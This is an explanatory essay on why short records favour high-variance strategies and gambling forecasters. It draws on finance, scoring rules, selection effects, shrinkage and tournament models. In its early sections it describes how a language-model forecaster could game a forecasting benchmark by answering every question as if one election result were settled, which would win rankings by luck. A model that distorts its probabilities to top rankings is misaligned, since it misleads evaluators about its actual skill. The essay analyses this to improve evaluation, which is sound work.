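# High-Variance Strategies and Mean Reversion: What Finance Suggests About Judging Forecasters on Short Records

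## The claim and the terms it needs

Forecasters assign probabilities to future events, such as a 70% chance that a central bank cuts rates by June or a 5% chance that a government falls. Once the date has passed, anyone can compare the probabilities with the outcomes and score the forecaster. Investors' returns form a similar record. People use both kinds of record to decide whom to trust, and they usually have to decide early, after a year or a few dozen questions, when luck still accounts for a good part of the result.

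Such a record covers a window, which is the fixed period, or the set of questions resolving in it, that counts towards the score. The calendar year 2025 is a window, and so is a set of 200 questions that resolve between January and June. When waiting for a window to close would take too long, analysts run a back-test, which simulates how a strategy or forecaster would have done on past data. A trader might apply a stock-picking rule to prices from 2015 to 2024 and find that it would have earned 14% a year. A researcher might give a language model only information from before September 2024 and then ask it about 2025.

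Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) compared forecasting with trading on this point in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. They worried that a forecaster could top a benchmark, a standard question set used to rank language models, by gambling well instead of by knowing more. They argued that finance had already met this problem, since "high variance strategies can perform strongly in a fixed period or back-test" and later revert to the mean. (Variance measures how widely results scatter around their average.) The remark takes up one sentence of the paper and rests on one citation. If the parallel holds, though, a ranking over a single year may reflect who gambled more than who can forecast.

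### A bet on one election

Their example puts a forecaster in September 2024, two months before the US presidential election, with a list of political and economic questions about 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins. We can call the election a shared hidden factor, meaning an unresolved event that affects the answers to many questions at once.

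An honest forecaster estimates the probability for each question under a Republican win and under a Democratic win, then averages the two, weighted by how likely each result is. A forecaster who cares only about finishing near the top should pick a winner and answer every question as if that candidate had already won. The pick need not be the likelier candidate. Paleka and colleagues note that it could be better to choose whichever result would make the following year easier to predict.

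To see what a forecaster gains from the gamble, suppose for illustration that each party has a 50% chance of winning the presidential election, and that collection of student loans has a 90% chance of resuming under a Republican president and a 30% chance under a Democrat. The honest forecaster reports 60%, and one who gambles on a Republican win reports 90%.

The usual way to compare them is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better: 80% on an event that happens scores 0.04, and 80% on one that does not happen scores 0.64. The two forecasters can expect these scores:

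| Reported probability | If the Republican wins | If the Democrat wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 90% (gambling) | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

The gambler's score is twice as good as the honest one half the time, but it is clearly worse on average. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term does not depend on the report. The second is the expected penalty for misreporting, here 0.3² = 0.09, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when forecasters report the probability they believe.

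So the Brier score does reward honesty, on average, over many elections. A benchmark contains one. With a hundred questions like the student loan one, the luck on individual questions mostly cancels out, while the luck on the election does not cancel at all, because every question carries it. Add a second gambler who backs the Democrats and the honest forecaster will almost always trail somebody. (Paleka and colleagues work through a coin-flip model with this structure in an appendix.)

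Switching to the log score does not remove the temptation. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better and zero is perfect. An 80% forecast scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it does not. Like the Brier score, the log score is a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A 99% forecast that fails scores −4.61, while a Brier score can never be worse than 1. In the student loan case, the gambler averages −0.98 against the honest forecaster's −0.67, but still scores better whenever the Republican wins.

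Calibration is a worse guide, because within one window it can favor the wrong person. A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability *p* happen a fraction *p* of the time, so about 70 of 100 events given 70% should occur. In the earlier example of a hundred questions built like the student loan one, about 90 of the events happen if a Republican wins. The gambler, who said 90% each time, then looks very well calibrated, while the honest forecaster, who said 60% each time, looks badly underconfident despite having made no mistake that anyone could have identified in September 2024.

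Calibration can mislead even without a hidden factor, as Paleka and colleagues show with a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but doesn't indicate who is more likely to be chosen. Another who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about half a percent to everyone else has a worse calibration record but a much more useful forecast.

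A Brier score means little on its own. A forecaster who knows only how often an event occurs, and forecasts that frequency, can expect a score of 0.25 on coin tosses and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance, with no difference in skill. People therefore rank forecasters on the same questions, and a high-variance strategy can improve a forecaster's chance of a high rank.

A forecaster can come top by luck without meaning to gamble. Some do gamble deliberately. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who had shaped the answers to raise the chance of finishing first. But suppose that researchers test thirty language models, each with its own unexamined political leanings, on questions about an election. A few will happen to lean the way the election went, and one of those will probably come top. Its score will overstate its ability because the researchers picked it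 for that score. This upward bias in any record chosen as the best of many is called a selection effect.

Paleka and colleagues leave open whether current models behave like the election gambler. To gain from the bet, a model has to carry the same assumption through all its answers. They doubt that models are coherent enough to do this, and cite the earlier *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025). The arithmetic of the gamble is sound, but data are needed to determine how much of any real leaderboard it explains.

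### What reverts, and to what

"Revert to the mean" can describe at least three different events, and the claim needs only one of them.

The claim depends on regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a less extreme one because the first was partly luck. If a large class guesses every answer on a true/false test of 100 questions, the top tenth will average about 59. If those students guess again on a second test, they will average about 50. Their ability has not changed, but they were selected for first scores that were high by luck. Real records mix skill with luck, so the best performers usually keep some of their lead. How much they keep is their persistence, the degree to which good performers in one period are good performers in the next.

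Price mean reversion is the claim that an asset's price tends to return to its own average after moving away from it. This may be true of some assets and false of others, but the argument about rankings holds either way. If share prices moved at random, with no pull towards any average, last year's best fund would still tend to look ordinary this year. If prices did revert, a fund still holding last year's winners could do worse than its own average for a while, which regression to the mean alone would not lead us to expect.

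A strategy can also lose a real edge. For example, a trader may notice that a certain kind of share is underpriced and profit until others notice too. The annual results can look the same as when luck runs out, with a good year followed by a poor one, but the strategy's true average has fallen, whereas in regression to the mean it was modest all along. Looking at the years before the good one is a partial check, because a real edge should normally have shown up in several earlier periods, while a lucky year tends to have ordinary years on both sides.

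A volatile strategy regresses towards its own long-run average, which may be higher or lower than its rivals'. For example, a share fund might average 10% a year with wide swings, while a bond fund steadily earns 4%. After a year in which the share fund gains 50%, its expected return for the next year is about 10%, which is much lower but still above the bond fund's 4%. Reversion alone is therefore not evidence that the volatile strategy was a bad one.

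### Volatility and the Sharpe ratio

Investors typically adjust for such swings with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate (roughly, what short-term government debt pays) divided by volatility. Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, the typical distance of a return from the average. A fund that earns 15% one year and 5% the next has the same 10% average as a fund that earns 40% and then loses 20%, but its volatility is 5 points rather than 30.

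*Risk-Adjusted Performance of Mutual Funds* (Simons, 1998) gives an example that shows why dividing return by volatility helps. Fund X has an expected return of 12% above the risk-free rate and a volatility of 9%, for a Sharpe ratio of 1.33. Fund Y has an expected return of 6% above the risk-free rate and a volatility of 4%, for a ratio of 1.5. X ranks first by return, but an investor with $1,000 can borrow another $1,000, put the full $2,000 into Y, and get the same expected 12% with a volatility of 8%. This assumes that the investor can borrow at the risk-free rate, which few households can.

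Simons also observes, in a footnote, that the Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of observations works as a *t*-statistic, which is used to test whether an average differs from zero by more than chance would allow. The imaginary fund that Simons uses throughout the article beat the risk-free rate by an average of 1.60% a month over twelve months, with a monthly volatility of 3.28%. That is a strong year, a little over 19% above Treasury bills. But the fund's monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.49, which gives a *t*-statistic of about 1.7, short of the 2 or so that statisticians usually require. A fund with a more ordinary annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would need sixteen years to reach 2.

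Paleka and colleagues recommend that forecasting adopt this kind of risk adjustment. But volatility within one window can miss the risk that matters most. The election gambler's scores may look good in every month of 2025, because the one large risk was over before the year began. The paper's other recommendation, which handles this better, is to test forecasters on several non-overlapping windows and to move the forecast date as well as the dates on which the questions resolve, so that the 2024 election is an open risk in only one test. A forecaster who relies on big bets should find it hard to do well in all of them.

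### The source for the finance claim

Paleka and colleagues cite Sharpe's *Capital Asset Prices* (1964) for the claim that high-variance strategies do very well and then revert, but the paper does not contain that finding.

Sharpe asked how a market would price risk if all investors were careful. Investors in his model judge an investment only by its expected return and standard deviation. They can all borrow and lend at the same interest rate, and they agree about the prospects of every asset. Sharpe called these assumptions "highly restrictive and undoubtedly unrealistic" and asked readers to judge the theory by its implications. Prices adjust until every asset is part of some efficient combination, meaning one whose expected return can't be raised without adding risk and whose risk can't be reduced without lowering expected return. Expected return then rises in a straight line with standard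 deviation among efficient combinations.

For single assets, however, Sharpe found no consistent relationship between total risk and expected return. Only systematic risk earns a higher expected return. This is the part of an asset's movement that follows the efficient combination and, plausibly, the economy as a whole. Investors can remove the rest by holding many assets, so bearing it earns no extra return.

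Sharpe tests no trading rule, ranks no funds and uses no return data; the observations in the one scatter plot are hypothetical. The model covers a single period, from an investor's present wealth to final wealth, so it has no later period in which returns could revert. If anything, the theory counts against a careless reading of the claim. It implies that a strategy that is volatile because it carries a lot of systematic risk should earn more than its rivals in the long run, while one that is volatile because it holds only three shares should not.

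The citation may be a slip. Paleka and colleagues cite the same 1964 paper a few lines later for risk-adjusted returns, but Simons traces the Sharpe ratio to a 1966 article. Sharpe's list of publications, Stanford University's *Online Articles and Papers*, gives that article as "Mutual Fund Performance", an early empirical study of funds that introduced the measure, so it is at least the right kind of work to cite. A wrong reference leaves the claim unsupported, though not necessarily false.

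The 1964 paper is still useful because it shows where the analogy between trading and forecasting fails. Markets can pay people to bear risk, but proper scoring rules never reward forecasters for it. Given the same information, a forecaster who treats a coin-toss election as settled has a worse long-run average than one who reports honest probabilities, by exactly the squared gap between the two reports. So the election gambler has no higher mean to revert to, as a volatile fund may. Equal information matters to this comparison because a forecaster who knows more will also report probabilities closer to 0 and 1 and will deserve the better score, though on one short record that forecaster can look the same as a lucky gambler.

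Support for the finance half of the claim has to come from the records of funds and traders over successive periods, and from studies that test strategies out of sample, meaning on data that nobody used to build or choose them. Support for the forecasting half can come from the mathematics of contests that reward only the winner, laboratory experiments, human tournaments, prediction markets (where people trade contracts on future events), and the recent rankings of language models that prompted the comparison.

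## Why the best short record usually belongs to a volatile strategy

The average return in a short record is the strategy's true mean, which is what it would earn on average over a very long time, plus noise from luck. If each year's luck is independent, the noise in a *T*-year average has a standard deviation of σ/√*T*, where σ is the annual volatility. For a strategy with 20% volatility, that is 20 percentage points after one year, 10 after four and 4 after 25.

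*T* is the number of independent draws of luck, which may be far smaller than the number of entries in the record. For the election gambler's hundred questions, *T* is close to 1.

### The best of many draws

Noise is as likely to hurt an entrant as to help, but a ranking puts the luckiest entrants at the top. Suppose *N* entrants all have a true mean of zero, and each record is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected value of the best record is at most σ√(2 ln *N*).

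*Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025), a paper on choosing among very many options, gives a short proof that the expected maximum of *N* normal records with mean zero and standard deviation σ is at most σ√(2 ln *N*). For any positive number δ, the largest of the *N* values of e^(δ*X*), where *X* is a record, cannot exceed their sum. Each value has an expected value of e^(σ²δ²/2), so the sum has an expected value of *N* times that. Taking the logarithm and dividing by δ gives an upper limit on the expected maximum of (ln *N*)/δ + σ²δ/2, because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. This limit is lowest at δ = √(2 ln *N*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln *N*).

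For small fields the true figure is well below this limit. A table from the University of Washington covers the smallest samples, and a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* covers the larger ones:

| Entrants | Upper limit, in standard deviations | Expected best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 |
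| 50 | 2.80 | 2.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 |

The winner's expected luck depends more on volatility than on the number of entrants. Going from 50 entrants to 1,000 raises it by less than 50%, whereas quadrupling the volatility quadruples it.

### One hundred strategies

Now suppose that 50 strategies are steady, with a true mean return of 2% a year and a volatility of 5%, and 50 are volatile, with a true mean of 0% and a volatility of 20%. Returns are measured above the risk-free rate, normally distributed, and independent across strategies. Anyone who knew the true figures would choose a steady strategy, which has a higher mean return and lower volatility.

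After one year, the best steady strategy should have returned about 2 + 2.25 × 5 = 13%, and the best volatile one about 0 + 2.25 × 20 = 45%. A steady strategy would rank first in only about one year in 100,000. The winner is nearly always volatile, so its expected return next year is 0%, and it is as likely to lose money as to make it. The worst volatile strategy should have lost about 45%, but people who look only at the top of the ranking never see it.

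The imbalance grows as the results become more extreme:

| Return in one year | Chance for a steady strategy | Chance for a volatile strategy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 5.5% | 31% | 6 |
| Above 20% | 0.016% | 16% | 1,000 |
| Above 30% | 1 in 90 million | 6.7% | 6 million |

Hill and Fox (2022) proved in *Extreme Tail Ratios and Overrepresentation among Subpopulations with Normal Distributions* that for any two different normal distributions, one is more likely to produce a value above any sufficiently high threshold, and the ratio of the two probabilities grows without limit as the threshold rises.

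A longer window helps less than one might hope. Over 25 years the noise falls to a fifth of its one-year size, so the best steady strategy should average about 4% a year and the best volatile one about 9%. A steady strategy would still win only about one such contest in 800. The two best averages would not draw level for about 285 years. (These are simple averages. With compounding, a strategy that averages 0% with 20% volatility actually loses about 2% a year, so an investor in the volatile group would do worse than the figures suggest.)

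Comparing two strategies picked at random gives a better answer than looking at the winner. A steady strategy beats a volatile one 54% of the time over one year and 69% of the time over 25 years. In *Exploration and exploitation*, March (1991) modeled how the effect of variance depends on the number of rivals. One organization competes with *N* identical rivals for the best result, so an ordinary entrant would win 1/(*N* + 1) of the time. Against a single rival, a higher mean always gives a better than even chance of winning, whatever the variance. With more rivals, extra variance can make up for a lower mean, and as *N* grows without limit, the mean stops mattering. Variance also makes coming last more likely, so it hurts an organization that only wants to avoid that.

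### When luck is shared

The example assumes that the strategies' luck is independent, which raises the winner's expected record. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random networks, notes that for large groups of normal variables, independence gives the highest expected maximum. *The graph alignment problem* (2024), which concerns matching two networks, contains a formula that explains why. If every pair of records is equally correlated, each record is the sum of a shared part and a separate part. The best record is then the shared part plus the best separate part, and adding strategies can raise only the best separate part.

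If half the variance of the volatile strategies comes from a shared factor, such as the stock market, the part specific to each strategy has a standard deviation of 14 points instead of 20, and the best volatile strategy should show about 32% instead of 45%. But the shared factor also moves all fifty up or down together, and in about one year in eight it will push them down far enough for a steady strategy to win.

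Someone who saw only that year might conclude that caution works better than boldness, and a good year alone might suggest the opposite. Likewise, if most election gamblers happen to back the losing candidate, an honest forecaster may look brilliant.

### Ranking by Sharpe ratio

The volatile winner benefits from its volatility and from being the luckiest of many entrants. Ranking by Sharpe ratio corrects for the volatility but not the luck. The steady strategies have a true annual Sharpe ratio of 2/5 = 0.4, and the volatile ones have 0. If we treat volatility as known, which is nearly true when we have daily returns, the standard error of an annual ratio measured over *T* years is about 1/√*T* for every strategy.

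After one year, the best steady strategy should have a ratio of about 2.65 and the best volatile one about 2.25, and ranking by ratio puts a steady strategy first about three-quarters of the time. After 25 years, the expected ratios are about 0.85 and 0.45, and a steady strategy ranks first more than 99% of the time. Ranking the same 25-year records by return instead puts a volatile strategy first more than 99% of the time.

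The one-year winner's Sharpe ratio is mostly luck. If the winner is a steady strategy, its ratio of 2.65 is more than six times its true ratio of 0.4, and it should earn 2% next year. Its *t*-statistic after one year is also 2.65, above the usual threshold of 2, but that threshold is meant for a test of one strategy, and here a hundred competed. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) corrects the ratio for the number of strategies tried.

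Even without selection, a real edge takes a long time to show. The expected *t*-statistic reaches 2 after (2/ratio)² years, which is 16 years for a ratio of 0.5, 25 years for the steady strategies here, and 400 years for a strategy that earns the same 2% with a volatility of 20%. These figures are optimistic because the *t*-statistic is itself noisy. After 16 years, half of all strategies with a true ratio of 0.5 will still fall short of 2. It takes 36 years for about five in six of them to reach it.

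### How much to discount a record

An investor who has to choose sooner can discount each record according to how noisy it is. Suppose that the true means within a group of strategies vary around the group's average with a standard deviation of τ. The observed means vary more than that, because each also contains noise, and their variance is τ² + σ²/*T*. True differences account for τ² of this total. So when one record is a point higher than another, on average a share τ²/(τ² + σ²/*T*) of that point comes from a better true mean, and the rest comes from luck. This gives the formula:

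expected true mean = group mean + [τ²/(τ² + σ²/*T*)] × (observed mean − group mean)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each estimate towards the group mean. The formula is exact when both the true means and the noise follow normal distributions, and otherwise it is the best straight-line estimate.

In the original example all the volatile strategies have the same true mean, so τ is zero, the record gets no weight, and the 45% winner shrinks all the way to 0%. To make the example more realistic, suppose that true means vary by 2 points in each group:

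| | Steady, 1 year | Volatile, 1 year | Steady, 25 years | Volatile, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the record | 14% | 1% | 80% | 20% |
| Best observed mean | 14% | 45% | 7% | 10% |
| Its expected true mean | 3.7% | 0.4% | 6.0% | 2.0% |

In both windows, the volatile winner leads on the observed figures but trails on the expected ones. One year's record is almost no evidence of how good a volatile strategy is. A steady strategy needs just over six years before its record should get half the weight in judging how good it is, and a volatile one needs a hundred.

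The formula needs a value for τ, and some evidence suggests caution about assuming a large one, as people who admire winners tend to do. Polson and Scott (2010), in *Good, great, or lucky?*, examined the return on assets of 53,038 listed firms in 93 countries over 45 years, looking for firms that had consistently beaten their peers. After allowing for the number of firms they searched and for the tendency of a firm's results to carry over from one year to the next, they concluded that demonstrably superior performance was quite rare. This suggests that many celebrated records would shrink a good deal, though it does not prove that firms hardly differ, since a real but modest difference can be impossible to demonstrate.

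### Why the most extreme performers may not be the most able

Among strategies with the same volatility, window and group mean, shrinkage gives every record the same weight, so the strategy with the best record still has the highest expected true mean. That changes when volatility differs between strategies and the investor cannot see it. In the original 100-strategy example, suppose an investor knows only last year's returns. A strategy that earned 2% is probably steady, and its expected return next year is 1.6%. The expected return is 1.1% for a strategy that earned 10%, 0.3% for one that earned 15%, and almost zero for one that earned 20%. The best choice is a strategy that earned about 2%.

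Denrell and Liu, who study organizations and decision-making, made the general argument in a 2012 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, "Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability". They argued that what matters is "whether extreme performance could be achieved by skill or requires luck".

The blog review *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes the two models in the study it reviews. In one, simulated players with different levels of skill play repeatedly, and each success makes the next more likely, as when a product sells because it is already popular. Very skilled players do well, but they are rare and have little room to gain from this effect. Moderately skilled players are common, and the luckiest of them take many of the top places. The other model drops this feedback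 and adds random noise to each player's skill. When the noise is large, many of the top places again go to very lucky players of moderate skill.

*Coming second place means you win in the end, according to scientist* (Hosie, 2017) describes a simulated game of 50 rounds and five million players, in which the top finishers were about five percentage points less skilled than players lower down. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) adds that, for this to happen, the strength of the feedback has to vary more than skill does. Extreme success then comes mostly from settings where early luck compounds, so it is stronger evidence about the setting than about the person.

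Some forecasting settings are like this too. Denrell and Liu's *Exceptional Performance*, a project outline for students, includes among the lucky people at the top "those who made the wildest prediction that happened to be true". This fairly describes the election gambler.

Real data fit the argument, though none isolate the mechanism. Liu and Tsay cite an analysis of 8,297 acts on the US Billboard chart from 1980 to 2008. For acts that reached the top 20, the next single peaked between 40 and 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects. However, a novelty hit may fade for reasons unrelated to snowballing luck.

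The blog review covers a study of about 49,000 Swedish men that compared their scores on a military cognitive test with their later earnings. Scores rose with earnings up to about 600,000 kronor a year, then leveled off and dipped slightly at the very top. This is weaker evidence than it may look, because a cognitive test measures only some of what makes a person good at a job, and scores at the top mostly leveled off rather than fell.

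In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 firms to test how the distribution and timing of luck matter. Each firm was equally likely to have high or low skill, and in each period the worst-performing tenth were replaced with new firms. Each firm drew its luck once, on entry, and kept it. When the luck came from a normal distribution, the share of high-skill firms rose steadily. When it came from a distribution with very long tails, in which extreme luck is fairly common, the share rose at first and then fell back to nearly 50%, where it had started, because only firms with extreme luck could survive that long.

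When the firms drew new luck in every period, the share of high-skill firms rose under both distributions. Surviving several independent tests is better evidence of skill than one spectacular result. This supports the advice of Paleka and colleagues to test forecasters on separate windows, provided that luck in one window is independent of luck in the others.

### When the argument fails

When there are very few entrants, the ranking has few lucky results to pick from. If one steady strategy competes against one volatile strategy, the steady one wins a one-year contest slightly more than half the time. But with two of each, a volatile strategy finishes first in nearly two years out of three.

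Large differences in skill can also outweigh noise. With fifty strategies in each group, the steady group's true mean would have to be about 34 points higher for its best one-year result to match the volatile group's. Over 25 years, the gap would have to be about 7 points. Few investors have a 34-point edge, but skill in other fields may vary more.

*Modeling the variability of rankings* (2010) examines why the very top and bottom of many rankings, such as those of universities, change little from year to year. It explains that true quality sometimes has long tails, so the best institutions are far apart, while those in the middle are close together and swap places through noise. A forecaster who is far better than everyone else will probably come first despite the gamblers. But a large gap between first place and the rest is not enough to identify such a forecaster, because long-tailed luck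 also produces large gaps.

The argument also fails when investors earn a real premium for variance. Suppose the volatile strategies have a true mean of 8% instead of 0%. The best of them should then show about 53% after one year and earn 8% the next. An investor who followed the winner would still earn more than the 2% from a steady strategy, although any other volatile strategy would have done just as well. Both groups would have a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, so an investor able to borrow cheaply could get the same result by scaling up a steady strategy. Forecasters earn no such premium under a proper scoring rule.

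## What a forecaster should report when only first place pays

So far, the winners have been the luckiest of the entrants whose forecasts happen to be volatile. A forecaster can also make their score more volatile on purpose, by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. This worsens their expected score under a proper scoring rule, but it may raise their chance of finishing first, which is all that matters in a contest that pays only the winner.

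### What a distortion costs and what it buys

Suppose an event has a true probability *p*. An honest forecaster reports *p* and a rival reports *q*. Under the Brier score, the rival does worse by (*q* − *p*)² on average, as in the student loan example. On a single question, the score difference (the rival's score minus the honest forecaster's) is (*q* − *p*)(*q* + *p* − 2) if the event happens and (*q* − *p*)(*q* + *p*) if it does not. These two values differ by 2|*q* − *p*|. A quantity that takes one of two values with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p* has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)) times the distance between them, so the standard deviation of the score difference is 2|*q* − *p*|√(*p*(1 − *p*)).

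The average loss from distorting a forecast grows with the square of the distortion, while the standard deviation grows only in proportion to it. Small distortions therefore add a lot of luck for very little average loss. If the true probability is 50% and the rival reports 60%, the rival gains 0.09 when the event happens and loses 0.11 when it does not. The average loss is 0.01, and the standard deviation is 0.10.

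Over independent questions, the expected loss from misreporting grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the standard deviation grows only in proportion to its square root, so honest reporting eventually scores better. The table shows how far ahead it is after 100 even-odds questions if the rival misses by the same amount on each, too high or too low at random. A perfect forecaster reports 50% every time and scores exactly 25.

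| Distortion on each question | Rival's expected total | Standard deviation | Chance of beating the perfect forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 25.01 | 0.1 | 46% |
| 5 points | 25.25 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 10 points | 26 | 1 | 14% |
| 20 points | 29 | 2 | 2% |

The 10-point case comes from Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, who puts the chance at around 15%. (The exact figure is 13.6% for an outright win and 4.8% for a tie.) MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gets 16% from a normal approximation and finds that it takes 400 questions to reduce the chance to 2%.

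None of these distortions helps against a single honest opponent, because copying the opponent's 50% guarantees a tie and half the prize. But if 99 honest opponents all report 50% throughout, a hundredth forecaster who does the same ties with them and has a 1% chance of the prize. A forecaster who instead reports one percentage point away from 50% on every question has a 46% chance.

We can never observe true probabilities, but the formula still helps to compare two real forecasters. MacKay, a mathematician at the University of York, notes that since 4*p*(1 − *p*) is never more than 1, if two people's forecasts typically differ by δ, the standard deviation of the gap between their average scores over *N* questions is at most δ/√*N*. For forecasts that differ by 10 points over 100 questions, a gap of less than 0.02 could easily be luck. MacKay won the department's 2010 World Cup forecasting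 contest by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concludes that the win was probably luck.

### Aldous's tournaments

Aldous simulated contests with 100 questions and 300 contestants. Ten questions have a true probability of 5%, ten have 15%, and so on up to 95%. Each contestant has a fixed error size and, on every question, reports the true probability plus or minus that error, with equal chance. The error sizes are evenly spaced from zero for the best contestant to 30 percentage points for the worst.

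A contestant whose error is 5 points smaller than a rival's has about a 75% chance of getting the better score, and one whose error is 10 points smaller has about a 90% chance. Among all 300 contestants, however, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won.

The best contestants all give nearly the same answers, so they get nearly the same score. Contestants with errors of around 10 points give answers that differ from one another. They do worse on average, but a few of them happen to err toward the actual outcome on most of the questions.

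With this mix of questions, a contestant with error *d* whose luck is *z* standard deviations better than average finishes ahead of a perfect forecaster by about 8.2*dz* − 100*d*² points. The luckiest of 300 people should have a *z* of nearly 3, which makes the lead largest when *d* is about 0.12, or 12 percentage points. If errors are spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points, that is roughly the 120th most accurate contestant, so the winner comes from about that place in the field.

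Aldous then made everyone less accurate, moving the range of errors to 5–35 points, then 10–40, then 15–45. Better forecasters soon became more likely to win again, although the winners were still less concentrated among the very best than one might guess. This also fits the formula, because in the last of these fields even the best contestant is more than 12 points off, so extra error adds a larger penalty than good luck is likely to offset.

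The result held under some changes to the model. Drawing each error from a continuous range, instead of using one fixed size, made it stronger. In another version, half the contestants leaned towards overestimating and half towards underestimating. A near-perfect forecaster then tended to win when events happened about as often as their probabilities implied, but otherwise a biased one could win.

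Aldous reaches the odd conclusion that winning a tournament is strong evidence of superior ability only when the better forecasters are not reliably close to the truth. He also doubts the model's realism, mainly because it assumes that errors are independent across questions and contestants. In practice, people read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. Errors that everyone shares don't affect the ranking, so a real field of 300 contains fewer distinct guesses than the simulated one, and its luckiest contestant should benefit less from luck.

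Assuming that a forecaster's errors are independent across questions biases the model in the opposite direction, since someone who is too optimistic about one peace negotiation is probably too optimistic about the next.

### One coin behind every question

The election gambler is the extreme case, with a single error that runs through every answer. Paleka and colleagues reduce this to a model with coins. Someone secretly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, every later toss in the contest has a two-thirds chance of heads, and if it lands tails, every later toss has a one-third chance. Nobody knows how the hidden coin landed, so the honest forecast for each later toss is 50%. One forecaster reports that. Another bets on the hidden coin being heads and always reports two-thirds, and a third always reports one-third. Their expected log scores per toss, where closer to zero is better, are:

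| Reported chance of heads | If the hidden coin is heads | If the hidden coin is tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| One-half (honest) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| One-third | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

A gambler who commits to either side loses about 0.06 per toss on average, gaining roughly 0.06 when the guess is right and losing 0.17 when it is wrong. But the guess is right half the time, and a ranking depends only on who finished ahead.

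Over 100 tosses of the hidden coin, a forecaster who always reports two-thirds beats the honest forecaster about 48% of the time. If the tosses were of 100 unrelated fair coins, the same reports would win only about 4% of the time. As the number of tosses grows, the first forecaster's chance of winning falls towards zero with unrelated coins but rises towards one-half with a hidden coin, because whoever guessed the hidden coin correctly becomes more certain to lead. In a three-way contest over 100 tosses, the honest forecaster comes first only about 4% of the time, when the tosses split almost evenly.

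Paleka and colleagues use fixed reports, so their model shows that gambling can improve a forecaster's chance of finishing first, but not how rivals would respond. In a two-person contest, the honest forecaster still wins slightly more often than the gambler.

### When rivals gamble too

In the simplest contest, two forecasters predict one event and the better score wins a prize. Whoever reports the higher probability wins if the event happens and loses if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is 60% should therefore report 100%, which gives a 60% chance of winning against any lower report. Honestly reporting 60% gives the same chance if the rival reports less, but only a 40% chance if the rival reports more.

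Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied a milder version, in which forecasters care about both their own score and beating the other forecaster. They found that competitive forecasters should typically still exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1. They also showed how a decision maker who expects this can adjust the reported probabilities.

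With many forecasters, there is no longer an advantage in exaggerating in the same direction as everyone else. Suppose 100 people all believe that an event has a 70% chance. If 70 of them report 100% and 30 report 0%, each has a 1% chance of the prize, since 70 people share a 70% chance and 30 people share a 30% chance. Nobody can do better by switching sides. Anyone who honestly reported 70% would never win, because someone else's forecast would be exactly right whether or not the event happened.

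Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, proved that this holds generally when all forecasters share the same beliefs and there are enough of them. Everyone reports only 0 or 1 on every question. The share of forecasters who choose each combination of answers approaches the probability that the combination is exactly right, and the difference shrinks in proportion to one over the number of forecasters. Each individual report is useless as a probability, although in the example above the average of all 100 is exactly 70%.

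How many forecasters are "enough" depends on the number of questions. If nobody has chosen a particular combination of outcomes, a forecaster who chooses it wins whenever it comes true, and this is worth doing once its probability exceeds the ordinary share of the prize. Ten independent even-odds questions have 1,024 possible combinations, which a few thousand people might cover, but a hundred such questions have more than 10³⁰. The theorem therefore describes short contests with large fields well, but for long contests it indicates at most the direction of the incentive.

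The winner of the 2022 contest whom Paleka and colleagues quote had arrived at much the same idea. The winner estimated the chance of winning as the probability of being right divided by the number of competitors with similar predictions. By that rule, if a candidate has a 60% chance of winning an election and 80 of 100 gamblers back that candidate, each of the 80 has a 0.75% chance of the prize, while each of the 20 who back the underdog has a 2% chance.

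Forecasting quantities, such as next year's economic growth, creates a milder form of the same incentive. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models a contest in which forecasters share some public information and each also has a private clue. Suppose the public information points to growth of 2%, one forecaster's private clue points to 4%, and the two deserve equal weight. The honest forecast is 3%. But most rivals will be nearer to 2%, so a forecast above 3% would have less competition if it proved correct.

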